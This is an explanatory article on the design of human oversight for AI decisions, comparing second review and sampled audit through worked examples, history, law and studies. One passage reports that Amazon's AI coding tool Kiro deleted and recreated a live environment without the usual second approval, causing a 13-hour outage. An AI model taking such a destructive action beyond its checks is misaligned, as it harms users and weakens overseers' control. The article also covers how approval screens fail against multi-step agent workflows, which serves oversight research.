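# Second review for high-consequence AI decisions and sampled audit for low-consequence ones

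## What second review and sampled audit are

Second review and sampled audit are two ways to check decisions when an organisation makes more of them than its staff can carefully check one by one. Both predate computers. They matter to artificial intelligence (AI) because an AI system can produce decisions, or drafts of decisions, far faster than people can read them, so someone must choose which ones a person will check and when.

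In a *second review*, another reviewer checks a decision before it takes effect, either after or alongside the first reviewer. A *sampled audit* is a check of only some decisions, usually after they take effect, to learn how often the system errs. A common arrangement is to use second review for *high-consequence decisions*, where a single error can do serious or irreversible harm, and sampled audit for *low-consequence decisions*, where one error matters little and can be corrected. "Low" describes only the single case. An error of a few pounds is trivial in one payment, but may not be if it is repeated in several thousand.

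### A benefits office with 10,000 decisions a week

Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 decisions a week for a benefits office. In 500 of them, it stops somebody's benefits. These are high-consequence because a mistake can leave a household without rent money. The other 9,500 are low-consequence, such as small adjustments to a payment or requests for a missing form. The AI is wrong in 2% of each group, which makes 10 errors among the stopped benefits and 190 among the rest.

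A person needs 10 minutes to review one decision. The *miss rate*, which is the share of errors in reviewed decisions that the reviewer fails to notice, is 20% here. An *escaped error* is an error that takes effect because no check caught it.

If one person reviews every decision once, the reviews take 10,000 × 10 = 100,000 minutes, or about 1,667 hours, a week. Reviewers notice 80% of the 200 errors and miss the other 40.

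| Group | Decisions | AI errors | Hours to review each once | Errors caught | Errors escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-consequence | 500 | 10 | 83 | 8 | 2 |
| Low-consequence | 9,500 | 190 | 1,583 | 152 | 38 |
| Total | 10,000 | 200 | 1,667 | 160 | 40 |

That takes about 42 people, each working 40 hours a week on nothing else. They spend about 95% of their time on decisions where a single mistake hardly matters, and two households still wrongly lose their benefits every week. This is the basic reason to treat the two groups of decisions differently.

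This calculation is more optimistic than a real office would justify. It assumes that errors reviewers notice always get corrected, that reviewers never overturn a correct decision, and that the miss rate stays at 20% for every reviewer at all times. It also assumes that somebody knows the AI's error rate, which normally nobody does, and that is much of the reason for auditing.

### A filter and a measurement

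Second review can stop a wrong decision before it takes effect. If the reviewer sees that the AI has misread a claimant's income, the payments continue and the claimant may never hear about the error. This benefit is limited to the cases that somebody reviews.

A sampled audit is a very poor way to catch errors. Suppose auditors spend 50 hours reviewing 300 of the 9,500 low-consequence decisions. They can expect six errors in the sample and will notice about five. The office can correct those five, but around 185 errors will remain in the full set.

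The audit gives an estimate of the AI's error rate. Five errors in 300 decisions is a little under 2%, though chance can make the rate in a sample somewhat higher or lower than the true rate. An office that knows how often its auditors miss errors can adjust the estimate to account for them. The estimate is useful only if somebody acts on it. If the five errors share a cause, such as a form that the AI misreads, correcting that cause prevents errors in thousands of later decisions that nobody will review. If nobody acts on the results, the audit corrects only those five errors. *Acceptance Sampling*, a course chapter on the inspection of goods, makes a similar point that inspecting a sample cannot improve a batch, because the supplier determined its quality before it arrived, though sending the batch back might lead the supplier to improve.

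How auditors choose cases determines what they can conclude. In a *random sample*, they choose decisions by chance, so they can project the results to all decisions. In a *risk-targeted sample*, they choose decisions with features thought to predict errors, such as an unusual claim or low confidence from the AI. If the predictors are good, targeting should find more errors per hour. But auditors can't infer the overall error rate from the rate among suspicious cases, and an office that confuses the two will think its system is much worse than it is.

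### Where the two designs come from

One precursor of second review is the two-person rule, under which nobody may open a vault or handle a weapon alone. Pedersen (2017), in *Two-Person Control*, a history written at the American nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia, found the practice in use by 1855, on a shipment of gold from London to Paris. The railway company locked the gold in safes with two locks each and kept the keys in different places, so that nobody could open a safe on the train. Thieves with accomplices inside the company copied both keys and stole the gold. By 1914, American safe-deposit companies required two keys to open a box, one held by the customer and one by the company. The best-known use of the rule, in missile silos, came decades later.

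The two-person rule began as a defence against theft, and a person can turn a second key without judging whether the first person has made a mistake. A Navy-sponsored report of 1979 did not require either person to be able to detect errors. Pedersen points to later US Air Force instructions, in force since at least 1993, under which each person working on a nuclear weapon must be able to detect an incorrect or unlawful act. The official American definition of *two-person control*, in the glossary of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), now also requires both people to be capable of detecting incorrect or unauthorised procedures in the task at hand. The second person is a reviewer only if they meet this condition, so an office where a manager clicks "approve" on files they do not understand has a two-person rule but no second review.

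Medicine came to second review because of honest error rather than crime. After the Second World War, governments were X-raying whole populations for tuberculosis, and the American veterans' administration wanted to know which type of X-ray film worked best. *Errors and fallibility in radiology* (Lysen, 2023) describes the unexpected result, published in 1947. No type of film did better than the others, but the five expert readers disagreed with one another to an alarming degree. In that study and a 1949 follow-up, readers differed from their colleagues in about 30% of cases and from their own earlier readings in about 20%.

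One proposed remedy was *double reading*, a second, independent interpretation of the same image, either by another reader or by the same reader later. The researcher Yerushalmy tested it in 1950 and found that it reduced errors. He also argued that it paid for itself, since a missed case cost far more than an extra reading. Five years later, two British radiologists complained in *The Lancet* that their country still neglected it. Lysen suggests several reasons, including that a second reading could almost double the workload. That objection has persisted, and it helps explain why, from the 1990s on, developers of image-reading software offered their products as a cheaper second reader.

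The sampled audit comes from factories. Harold Dodge was an engineer at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, whose telephone system needed vast numbers of near-identical parts. He and a colleague, Harry Romig, worked out how few of them an inspector needed to check. *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (Dodge and Romig, 1929) used probability theory to guard against defective goods at the lowest inspection cost. They published a full set of tables in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (Dodge and Romig, 1941). According to *Harold F. Dodge*, a short biography from the American Society for Quality (ASQ), Dodge also helped to develop the US Army's sampling tables and taught at more than 30 of its training conferences.

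Under one plan from the 1941 tables, an inspector draws 170 parts at random from a lot of 1,000 and accepts the lot if no more than two are defective. If three or more are defective, inspectors check the remaining 830 and correct or replace every defective part. When 0.45% of parts are normally defective, this plan requires an average of 205 inspections per lot instead of 1,000. A lot with 3% defective parts has a one in ten chance of being accepted on the sample.

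This is closer to a filter than most audits of AI decisions are, because the parts wait while the inspectors work, and a bad sample leads to a check of every remaining part. Dodge and Romig were explicit that they used the number of defects in the sample to decide what to do next, not to estimate the quality of the lot. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?* makes the same point. An office that audits decisions after they take effect can no longer hold them back, so the audit mostly gives it an estimate of their quality. But the office can still switch to reviewing every decision of some type once a sample of that type looks bad enough.

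Dodge and Romig also assumed in their mathematics that inspectors never miss a defect. That may be close enough to true when someone measures a metal part with a gauge, but it is a bad assumption when someone reads a benefits file.

The split by consequence also has a precedent in this work. Dodge and Romig warned that sampling may not suit characteristics vital to the product when inspectors can feasibly check every piece. In a 1942 passage that NIST quotes, Dodge described a system with heavier inspection for more important characteristics and lighter inspection as quality improves. Organisations now use roughly the same arrangement for AI, with decisions in place of characteristics.

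### Who counts as the first reviewer

The term "second review" is ambiguous when an AI is involved. In some designs the AI counts as the first reviewer, or "reader" in radiology, and one person is the second. In others the AI makes the decision and two people check it.

In a lung cancer screening programme in Ishikawa, Japan, two doctors read every chest X-ray. For about 70% of examinations, a screening physician reads first and a specialist second. In *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?*, Yoshida, Takamatsu and colleagues (2026) asked whether software could replace the screening physician. They ran three AI models on 1,847 old examinations that the programme had marked as suspected cancer. The models found between 62.5% and 77.3% of the suspicious areas, compared with 59.3% for the human first readers. On normal images, the models raised between 6.5 and 14.7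 false alarms per 100 examinations, compared with 0.2 for the physicians, which would leave the specialist far more to dismiss. The researchers treated the specialist's reading as the correct answer, so abnormalities that the specialist overlooked could not count as misses.

In the benefits office, the AI makes the decisions, and the first and second reviewers are both people. So the 1,667 hours cover a first review of every decision but no second reviews.

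What the second reviewer knows matters as much as who reviewed first. A reviewer makes an *independent check* without seeing the first reviewer's conclusion, and a *primed check* after seeing or hearing it. Pedersen describes a strict version of independence in ISE-T, an experimental system for computer administrators. Two administrators each make the same change separately, and the change goes through only if their versions match. When the researchers asked test users to plant secret back doors, no two users did it in the same way, so the comparison exposed all of them.

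Independence is harder to maintain in ordinary work. According to Lysen, British researchers who studied miners' X-rays in 1960 found that doctors remembered the doubtful films months later, so a second reading by the same doctor was never fully independent. In the Dutch breast screening programme that *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* examined, second readers tried not to look at the first reader's opinion, but nothing prevented them from seeing it.

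A person who reviews an AI's output with the answer already on the screen is making a primed check. This kind of check is prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong, and *approval fatigue*, the loss of scrutiny that comes with answering many approval requests. Either one would raise the miss rate above the rate the office had planned for.

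An organisation can use second review and sampled audit on the same decisions. *Pneumococcal Conjugate Vaccine impact assessment in Bangladesh* describes a study of childhood pneumonia that used both. Two readers, picked at random from a pool of eight, interpreted each chest X-ray independently. If they agreed, their answer was final. If they disagreed, the image went to a third reader who did not know about the disagreement, and if that reader matched neither of them, to an expert. Separately, the expert reread a random 20% of all the images, and the panel received regular reports on its performance. If two readers made the same mistake, their wrong answer became final, and the expert could find it only if the image was in the 20% sample.

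## How decisions are sorted by consequence

The benefits office began with its decisions already in two groups, 500 stopped benefits and 9,500 smaller matters. A real office has to sort its decisions itself. If it puts a harmful decision in the low-consequence group, the decision will probably take effect before anyone reads it.

### What makes an error serious

The obvious way to sort decisions is by the size of the harm they could cause. The amount of money at stake is only a rough guide to that harm, since £50 matters more to a family without savings than to one with them.

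Errors of the same size can differ in whether anyone can undo them. A benefits office can repay a benefit it wrongly stopped, but it can't undo an eviction that happened in the meantime. Many errors are reversible only for a while, so it also matters how soon somebody notices. A claimant whose money stops will notice on payday and complain, but one who is overpaid £20 a week may never mention it. Each week's error looks harmless if judged by size alone, yet two years later the office may demand £2,080 back.

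Seck (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI*. Ordinary AI tools suit tasks where a wrong answer does limited harm, a person is available to catch it, and feedback comes soon enough to correct it. Seck contrasts these tasks with decisions on insurance appeals or permits, where people may discover an error only after it has done significant harm.

The remaining criterion is whether small errors add up. They can do so even when stakes are low as the AI researcher Paul Christiano defines it, because his definition requires only that no small number of decisions matters much. But accumulation is not by itself a reason for second review, because a sampled audit can detect repeated errors. If one misread form led to 1,000 overpayments of £20 a week, a random sample of 300 low-consequence decisions would contain about 30 of them, enough to expose the cause.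 Accumulation becomes a reason for second review if nobody audits the payments, or if the office is too slow to act on what its auditors find.

### Consequence and probability

None of these criteria concerns how likely an error is. "Risk" covers both likelihood and harm, so an organisation can sort decisions by likelihood alone and still call its system risk-based.

The expected loss from a decision is the probability of an error times the harm it would do. Suppose the AI gets 5% of small payment adjustments wrong, at an average cost of £20, and 1% of stopped benefits wrong, at an average cost of £1,500. The expected loss is 0.05 × £20 = £1 for each adjustment and 0.01 × £1,500 = £15 for each stopped benefit. An office that first reviewed the decisions most likely to be wrong would start with the adjustments, but reviewing a stopped benefit would prevent 15 times as much harm on average,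 assuming reviewers are equally good at catching both kinds of error.

Sorting by likelihood works well when every error does about the same amount of harm. Breast screening programmes that use an AI score to decide how many radiologists read a mammogram nearly meet this condition, because the error they most want to avoid is always a missed cancer. Sorting by likelihood works badly in an office that handles both £20 adjustments and rent money, where some errors do much more harm than others.

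Starting with consequence is also practical, because staff can usually tell from the type of decision how much harm a mistake could do, before anyone opens the file. The likelihood of a mistake is harder to estimate. If the estimate comes from the AI's own confidence, mistakes the AI is confident about will be rated unlikely.

### A legal category: biometric matches in the EU

The European Union's AI Act sets oversight requirements by type of system. Article 14 requires human oversight of every AI system that the Act classes as high-risk, in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context. Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing camera images of faces with a database. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, an organisation may not act on a match until at least two people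 with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

The recitals of an EU law, which precede its articles, explain the reasons for its rules. *Recital 73*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, justifies the extra check by the "significant consequences" of an incorrect match. The rule sorts purely by consequence, since it applies to every match regardless of how confident the system is. The recital also keeps the burden light by allowing the two people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the person operating the system. It can be enough for the system to log their verifications automatically.

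The law therefore guarantees two checks, but not that they are independent. An operator could confirm a match and pass it to a colleague who confirms it again. "Separately" may imply more than that, but neither passage requires the second person to work without seeing the first person's conclusion. Both people also start from the match the system proposed.

The two-person requirement has a large exception. It does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A wrong match in these areas could lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border, so by the recital's reasoning they are among the areas that most need a second check.

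The rule is also not yet in force. Amendments published in July 2026 delayed the obligations for this group of high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Systems already on the market by then must comply only if someone substantially modifies them later, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

A legal category is simple to apply and doesn't require anyone to estimate a decision's consequences, but equally serious decisions can fall outside it. Article 14(5) covers only biometric identification, so an AI system could wrongly stop a family's benefits without two people having confirmed the decision.

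### A quota: disability awards in the United States

In the United States, state agencies decide whether applicants for disability benefits are disabled, and the federal Social Security Administration checks some of their decisions. The statute, in the Social Security Administration's *Disability Determinations*, requires federal reviewers to check at least 50% of the states' awards on applications for disability insurance before anyone acts on them. Because of this timing, the check is a second review rather than an audit.

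Congress sorted decisions by type and by likelihood of error. It singled out awards and told the agency to fill the quota, as far as feasible, with those "most likely to be incorrect".

The Social Security Administration's *Annual Report on Social Security Pre-effectuation Reviews of Favorable State Disability Determinations* gives the results for the 2024 fiscal year. Reviewers checked 265,611 of these awards, or 51.1%. They returned 4.4% to the states for correction, and the agency expected 1.8% to become denials. A separate programme for disabled people with little income has the same 50% minimum. Together, the reviews cost about $74 million, including appeals, and the agency estimated they would save the federal government $919 million.

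The savings are large because a wrong award pays out for years. The agency expected that, after appeals, about 3,200 people would lose benefits the states had approved, saving roughly $290,000 per person. Recipients also have no reason to report a wrong award, whereas people wrongly refused benefits have good reason to appeal. Wrong awards are therefore harder to detect without review, which is a decent argument for reviewing awards first.

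A wrongful denial surely harms the individual more than a wrongful approval does, though, and denials are outside the quota. The agency may review them on its own initiative, but the law sets no minimum. The $919 million includes only the government's savings, so it isn't enough to decide which error deserves more of the reviewers' time.

A fixed share also doesn't account for differences in how much reviews save. Reviews of disability insurance cases saved about $14 for every dollar they cost, and reviews in the low-income programme saved about $3, yet the minimum for both is half of awards. When states decide that somebody should stay on disability insurance, the law requires only enough review "to assure a high level of accuracy", and the agency checked 2.5% of those decisions.

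### The author's rank: code changes at Amazon

In March 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon would sort code changes by who made them. After a series of outages, junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for any change made with AI, according to The Decoder's summary, *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*.

Amazon denied having such a requirement, Rogelberg (2026) reported in *‘Proceed with caution’*. In a statement, the company called reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools "false". It said that only one of the recent incidents involved an AI tool, which gave an engineer bad advice based on an outdated internal wiki, and that none involved AI-written code.

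Whether or not the rule existed, it would have sorted changes mainly by the probability of a mistake. Junior engineers presumably make more mistakes, but an outage can do as much damage when a senior engineer causes it. The rule would also have made a junior engineer's correction to a help page wait for a senior colleague to review it.

Other reports from the same weeks describe a rule based on consequence. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, cites an internal note in which an Amazon executive promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site. NDTV, relaying an article in *Business Insider*, describes a 90-day policy that required engineers to get two people to review each change to about 335 "Tier-1" systems, which can directly affect customers. Amazon reportedly lost 6.3 million orders in one of the outages behind the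 policy, after somebody deployed a change without formal approval.

Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reported both the policy and the denial. The two are compatible because a rule for important systems applies to every engineer who changes them, whether or not they use AI.

Either kind of rule fails if the system enforcing it lets an action through. In December 2025, engineers in Amazon's cloud division allowed Kiro, the company's AI coding tool, to make changes to a live service. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted the service for 13 hours, according to the *Financial Times* account in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. Such a change would normally have needed a second person's approval, but this one went through without it, reportedly because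 the company treated the tool as an extension of the engineer and gave it the same permissions.

Amazon blames user error, in the form of a misconfigured role, and says that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It describes the event as extremely limited, affecting one service in one region, and says it has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. In both accounts, the action went ahead because someone's permissions allowed it. Sorting by the action itself would have provided a good reason to stop it, since deleting a live environment is one of the clearest examples of a high-consequence action in software.

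### A model that routes each case

Seck's system, Cognitive Core, sorts case by case. It handles appeals from patients whose insurer has refused to approve a treatment, and it can overturn the refusal, uphold it, change part of it or send the case back. Its final step assigns the decision to one of four tiers:

- AUTO decisions take effect without review.
- SPOT CHECK decisions also take effect, and people review a 10% sample of them.
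- GATE decisions wait until a person has reviewed them.
- HOLD, the highest tier, also suspends the decision.

The system chooses the tier from several kinds of evidence. Ordinary software calculates how many of the required sources the AI retrieved and how many of the applicable rules it checked. The AI rates its own reasoning and certainty. In a separate step, it argues against its own conclusion, and a conclusion that fails this challenge tends to go to a person. The tier can rise from its default but never fall.

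Seck tested the system on 11 appeals. The paper's text puts five of them in the spot-check tier, but the case-by-case results show four, with six at GATE and one at HOLD. The headline figure is ten correct decisions, but the results show nine. Both wrong decisions were at GATE, so a person would have reviewed them before they took effect.

That is how a sorter should behave, but 11 cases are very weak evidence that it will keep doing so. Even if half of all spot-check decisions were wrong, four in a row would be right about 6% of the time. Seck also chose the cases to expose particular weaknesses, so they do not represent an insurer's normal caseload.

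The routing also depends on uncertainty as well as stakes. Of the six cases at GATE, three were there because the patient risked neurological harm and three because something in the rules or the reasoning looked uncertain. In the spot-check tier, clarity seems to have counted for more than stakes. One of its four cases concerned a patient with spinal cord damage whose appeal the rules clearly supported, and in another the system upheld an insurer's refusal. If the system were confidently wrong about such a refusal, there would be only a one in ten chance that a reviewer would see it, and a patient might go without treatment.

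The four approaches would give the benefits office quite different workloads. The AI there makes about 10 errors a week among the 500 benefits it stops. The nearest equivalent to the author's rank is the version of the AI that made the decision, so the table assumes that a new version handles a tenth of all cases and gets extra scrutiny.

| Approach | Decisions that get a second review | Hours a week | Wrongly stopped benefits put before the second reviewer |
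|---|---|---|---|
| Legal category | All 500 stopped benefits | 83 | 10 |
| 50% quota | 250 stopped benefits | 42 | 5 if chosen at random, more if targeting works |
| Author's rank | 1,000 decisions of all kinds | 167 | 1, or more if the new version is worse |
| Routing model | Whatever the model flags | Unknown in advance | Those that the model flags |

The author's rank works poorly here because most of the new version's decisions are low-consequence. It would work better if the office applied it only to decisions to stop benefits.

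### How harmful decisions reach the low tier

All four approaches will put some harmful decisions in the low tier. A category can be wrong from the start. For example, the benefits office treats a request for a missing form as low-consequence. If the office closes the claim of anybody who does not reply within four weeks, a request sent to an old address can lead to somebody losing their benefits, and no second reviewer will see that request.

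Other sorting rules also let through decisions that need a second review. A rule based on rank lets through senior people's mistakes, and a model that refers only its low-confidence decisions lets through its high-confidence mistakes. A £100 threshold lets through ten separate £20 cuts to the same household, which total £200. More careful labelling would help only up to a point, because people disagree about which of an AI agent's actions are risky.

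Even a fairly accurate sorter can let through a meaningful number of errors. If it puts 5% of decisions to stop benefits in the low tier, 25 of these decisions a week skip second review. If the AI is wrong in 2% of them, the office wrongly stops a household's benefits about 26 times a year without a second review. Better second reviewers would not prevent these errors, because they never see the files.

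### Harmless steps with a harmful result

Sorting is harder still when an AI agent does a task in many steps, because each step can belong in the low tier while the sequence does serious harm. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who wants an external auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent asks permission to send the auditor a file. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, but the agent built the file from raw invoice data several steps earlier, which the request doesn't show.

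The researchers tested whether a better approval screen helps people notice such cases. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four screens. Every volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests, for 960 decisions in total. The first screen gave a short description of the next action. The second added the action's exact details, such as the file and recipient. The third added the user's original instructions and a log of every earlier step. The fourth presented the same facts as the third, but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect, for example that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows. It did not tell the volunteer whether this broke the user's rules.

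| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

With the plainest screen, volunteers approved more than half of the unsafe requests. Giving them more information produced most of the improvement and roughly doubled the time they took. The benefit of stating the combined consequence is less certain. After adjusting for differences between volunteers and scenarios, the researchers estimated that it reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the full log, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers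 approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen.

These percentages probably don't carry over to ordinary work. Half of the requests were unsafe, and a professional reviewer who sees one unsafe request in several hundred may behave quite differently. The comparison between screens is more useful than the absolute numbers, and suggests that organisations should be wary of approval prompts that describe only the next action.

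The study also started once a request had reached a person. A sorter that judges each step separately might classify "send a file to an approved recipient" as low-consequence and never show anyone a screen. To avoid that, the sorter has to work out what sequence of steps the pending action would complete, which requires a reliable record of the earlier steps.

### Testing the sorter

An organisation could judge its sorter by what later goes wrong. For example, *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes how the Anthropic team that builds Claude Code, an AI coding tool, aims for the least human review time that does not increase incidents or "reverts" (changes that engineers later undo). InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026) describes the process as layers of automated checks and AI review, with "risk-based human approval".

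Incident counts are a sensible measure where errors come to light by themselves. People notice a software crash fairly quickly, but a security weakness may go undetected for years, and a claimant who is overpaid £20 is unlikely to report it. Where errors go unreported, the incident count can fall even while the sorter sends harmful decisions to the wrong tier.

Second review can't reveal high-consequence cases misfiled as low-consequence, because second reviewers see only what the sorter sends them. A risk-targeted sample is not much better if it relies on the same signs of danger as the sorter, since the misfiled cases lacked those signs. The American disability reviews have a similar limitation. The agency must also pick the likeliest errors when it selects the 2.5% of decisions to continue benefits that it reviews, so it can't project the error rate in that group to the other 97.5%.

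A random sample of the low tier can catch any misfiled decision, including kinds that nobody thought of. Auditors should check whether each case was in the right tier as well as whether the decision was correct. With 25 stopped benefits a week misfiled among roughly 9,500 low-tier decisions, a weekly random sample of 300 has about a 55% chance of including at least one, rising to about 96% over four weeks. Auditors who looked only for wrong decisions would catch far fewer misfiled cases, because the AI decides most of them correctly. They would find a wrongly stopped benefit less than once a year.

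## How a second reviewer catches what the first missed

When one person reviews the benefits office's 500 weekly decisions to stop a benefit, they notice eight of the 10 errors and miss two. Nobody knows which files contain the missed errors, so a second reviewer has to read all 500 to find them. How many they find depends on how careful they are and on whether they tend to miss the same things as the first reviewer.

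### The probability that both miss

If two reviewers each miss a fraction m of errors and their misses are independent, both miss a given error with probability m². At m = 0.2, 4% of errors escape both reviewers, instead of the 20% that escape one.

In practice the misses are usually related. To allow for this, give each reviewer a score of 1 for an error they miss and 0 for an error they notice. The average score is m, and its variance is m(1 − m). The covariance of the two reviewers' scores is the probability that both miss, minus m². Their correlation, r, is the covariance divided by the variance, and rearranging gives:

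P(both miss) = m² + r × m(1 − m)

At m = 0.2 and r = 0.5, the probability that both reviewers miss an error is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12. Each reviewer misses 20% of errors overall, but the second misses 0.12 / 0.2 = 60% of the errors the first missed.

The formula above also describes a second reviewer who copies the first verdict in a share r of cases and judges the rest independently. If the second reviewer copies half the time, both reviewers miss 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.12 of the errors, the same as before. So a correlation of 0.5 removes half of the second reviewer's benefit, and a correlation of 0.9 removes nine-tenths of it.

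The AI makes about 520 errors a year when it stops benefits. With each reviewer missing 20% of them, the results are:

| Reviewers | Errors that escape | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second also misses | Households wrongly cut off per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | – | 104 |
| Two, r = 0 | 4% | 20% | 21 |
| Two, r = 0.25 | 8% | 40% | 42 |
| Two, r = 0.5 | 12% | 60% | 62 |
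| Two, r = 1 | 20% | 100% | 104 |

Two reviewers' misses can be correlated even if the second never sees the first's verdict, because some errors are harder to spot than others. Suppose half of the errors are obvious and neither reviewer misses them, while the other half are subtle and each reviewer misses 40% of them. Each reviewer then misses 20% of all errors. Both miss 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 8%, rather than the 4% expected if their misses were independent, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.25. Some errors leave no trace in the file. If a claimant sent in a payslip and nobody scanned it, ten reviewers could read the file and all would approve the decision.

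The 20% miss rate is an assumption, but a plausible one. A report mentioned in IndustryWeek's *Quality Words from Dr. Deming*, a manufacturing podcast, suggests that inspecting every product in a factory still misses about 25% of defects.

### What the second reviewer gets to see

An office can give the same file to two reviewers at the same time and hide each one's verdict from the other. This *parallel and blind* arrangement is quick because neither reviewer waits for the other. It also lets the office estimate how many errors both reviewers missed. Suppose each reviewer notices 80 of the AI's errors over ten weeks, and 64 of these are the same errors. The second reviewer found 64 of the first reviewer's 80, or 80%, which suggests that the second reviewer finds 80% of all errors. The total would then be 80 ÷ 0.8 = 100. Together the reviewers noticed 96, so they both missed about four.

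This estimate is too low when the reviewers tend to miss the same errors. At r = 0.5, they would both catch 72 errors and would catch 88 between them. The same calculation gives a total of 80 × 80 ÷ 72, or about 89, so the office would conclude that one error had escaped when 12 had. High agreement between reviewers can mean that both are good or that both have the same blind spots, and the office can't tell which from their verdicts alone.

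In a *sequential and blind* arrangement, the second reviewer starts after the first has finished but doesn't see the verdict. To keep the check blind, the office has to forward the files that the first reviewer blocked as well as those that passed. Forwarding only the passed files would save time, but the second reviewer would then know that a colleague had approved every file in the queue. Including the blocked files adds about 33 files, or five and a half hours, a week if the first reviewer wrongly blocks 5% of correct decisions.

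In the remaining arrangement, the second reviewer works after the first and can see the first verdict. The second reviewer can then follow the first reviewer's reasoning, spot a slip in the arithmetic and ask about anything unclear. But seeing the verdict also primes the second reviewer. Someone who has just read that a claimant earns £400 a week is more likely to see £400 on a blurred payslip.

Few studies directly compare primed and independent checks. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed 13 studies of hospital double checks, and only three reported whether and how they distinguished the two kinds. In one, a simulation with 43 pairs of nurses, the experimenters planted a wrong drug and a wrong dose. Nurses who checked independently found both errors more often than nurses who made primed checks.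 This result fits the model, but the evidence is thin because only 21 of the pairs were in the double-check group. Koyama and colleagues doubt that a check on a real ward is ever fully independent, since the second nurse knows whose work it is and may trust an experienced colleague more.

### When the reviewers disagree

So far we have assumed that either reviewer can block a decision alone, so an error escapes only if both miss it. This is one of several possible rules, and it is the one Europe uses for biometric matches, where nobody may act on a match unless two people confirm it.

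The choice of rule also affects *false alarms*, which are correct decisions that reviewers wrongly block. Suppose each reviewer wrongly blocks 5% of the correct decisions. Of the 500 stopped benefits, 10 are wrong and 490 are correct. If the reviewers' mistakes are independent, and the third person is as accurate as the other two, an average week looks like this:

| Rule | Wrong decisions that take effect | Correct decisions blocked | Cases sent to a third person |
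|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer only | 2.0 | 25 | 0 |
| Either reviewer can block | 0.4 | 48 | 0 |
| Both must agree to block | 3.6 | 1 | 0 |
| A third person settles disagreements | 1.0 | 4 | 50 |

Requiring both reviewers to agree before blocking a decision lets through more errors than having one reviewer. An office that adopted this rule would pay for twice as many reviews and wrongly cut off more households. The rule makes sense only where a false alarm is worse than a missed error, for example when reviewers are deciding whether to accuse a claimant of fraud.

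Letting either reviewer block a decision catches the most errors, but it nearly doubles the false alarms, and reworking those files causes delays. If the office is about to stop a benefit, a delay gives the household another week of payments, which does little harm compared with a wrongful stop. But each false alarm about starting a benefit leaves a family waiting for money it is entitled to.

A third person who sees only the files on which the first two disagreed removes most of the false alarms but adds some misses. About one file in ten has to wait for this person. With a more skilled third person, who misses only 5% of errors, about 0.6 wrong decisions a week would take effect. Even a perfect one couldn't get this below 0.4, because they would never see the errors that both of the others missed.

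Files that the reviewers disagree on are more likely than average to contain an error. Under the same assumptions, about 6% of them do, compared with 2% of all files and roughly 0.1% of those that both reviewers pass. When both reviewers block a decision, there is an 84% chance that it is wrong.

### Two screeners for research abstracts

Much of the best evidence on the value of a second reviewer comes from systematic reviews, in which researchers try to find every study on a question. Screeners read thousands of abstracts and discard the irrelevant ones. If they discard a relevant study by mistake, the review will probably omit it.

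In *Single reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent relevant studies* (Gartlehner, Affengruber and colleagues, 2020), 280 online participants screened 2,000 abstracts from two published reviews, making 24,942 decisions, or about 12 per abstract. Single screeners missed 13.4% of the relevant studies, and pairs missed 2.5%. If the misses had been fully independent, pairs would have missed 0.134², or 1.8%. The difference implies a correlation of only about 0.06 between the two screeners' misses, so adding the second screener helped nearly as much as adding a fully independent one would have. This estimate is rough because the 95% interval for pairs ran from 1.2% to 4.9%, and the upper end would imply a correlation of about 0.27.

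Using two screeners also increased false alarms. Single screeners kept 20.8% of the irrelevant abstracts, while pairs kept 31.3%. If screeners had made these mistakes independently, pairs would have kept about 37%, so screeners evidently tended to wrongly keep the same irrelevant abstracts, much more than they tended to miss the same relevant ones.

The study was a randomised trial, but the researchers randomly assigned people to abstracts, not to working alone or in pairs. They calculated how pairs would perform from the participants' decisions. The result therefore shows what two people can achieve if neither relies on the other, but it can't show whether people become less careful when they know somebody else will read the same abstract.

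An earlier study, *Identification of randomized controlled trials in systematic reviews* (2002), found the same pattern. Single reviewers missed an average of 8% of eligible reports, ranging from none to 24%, while pairs missed almost none. Of the records both reviewers thought might be relevant, 81% were eligible, compared with 22% of those they disagreed on. Although most disputed records were ineligible, discarding them all would have lost a good number of eligible studies.

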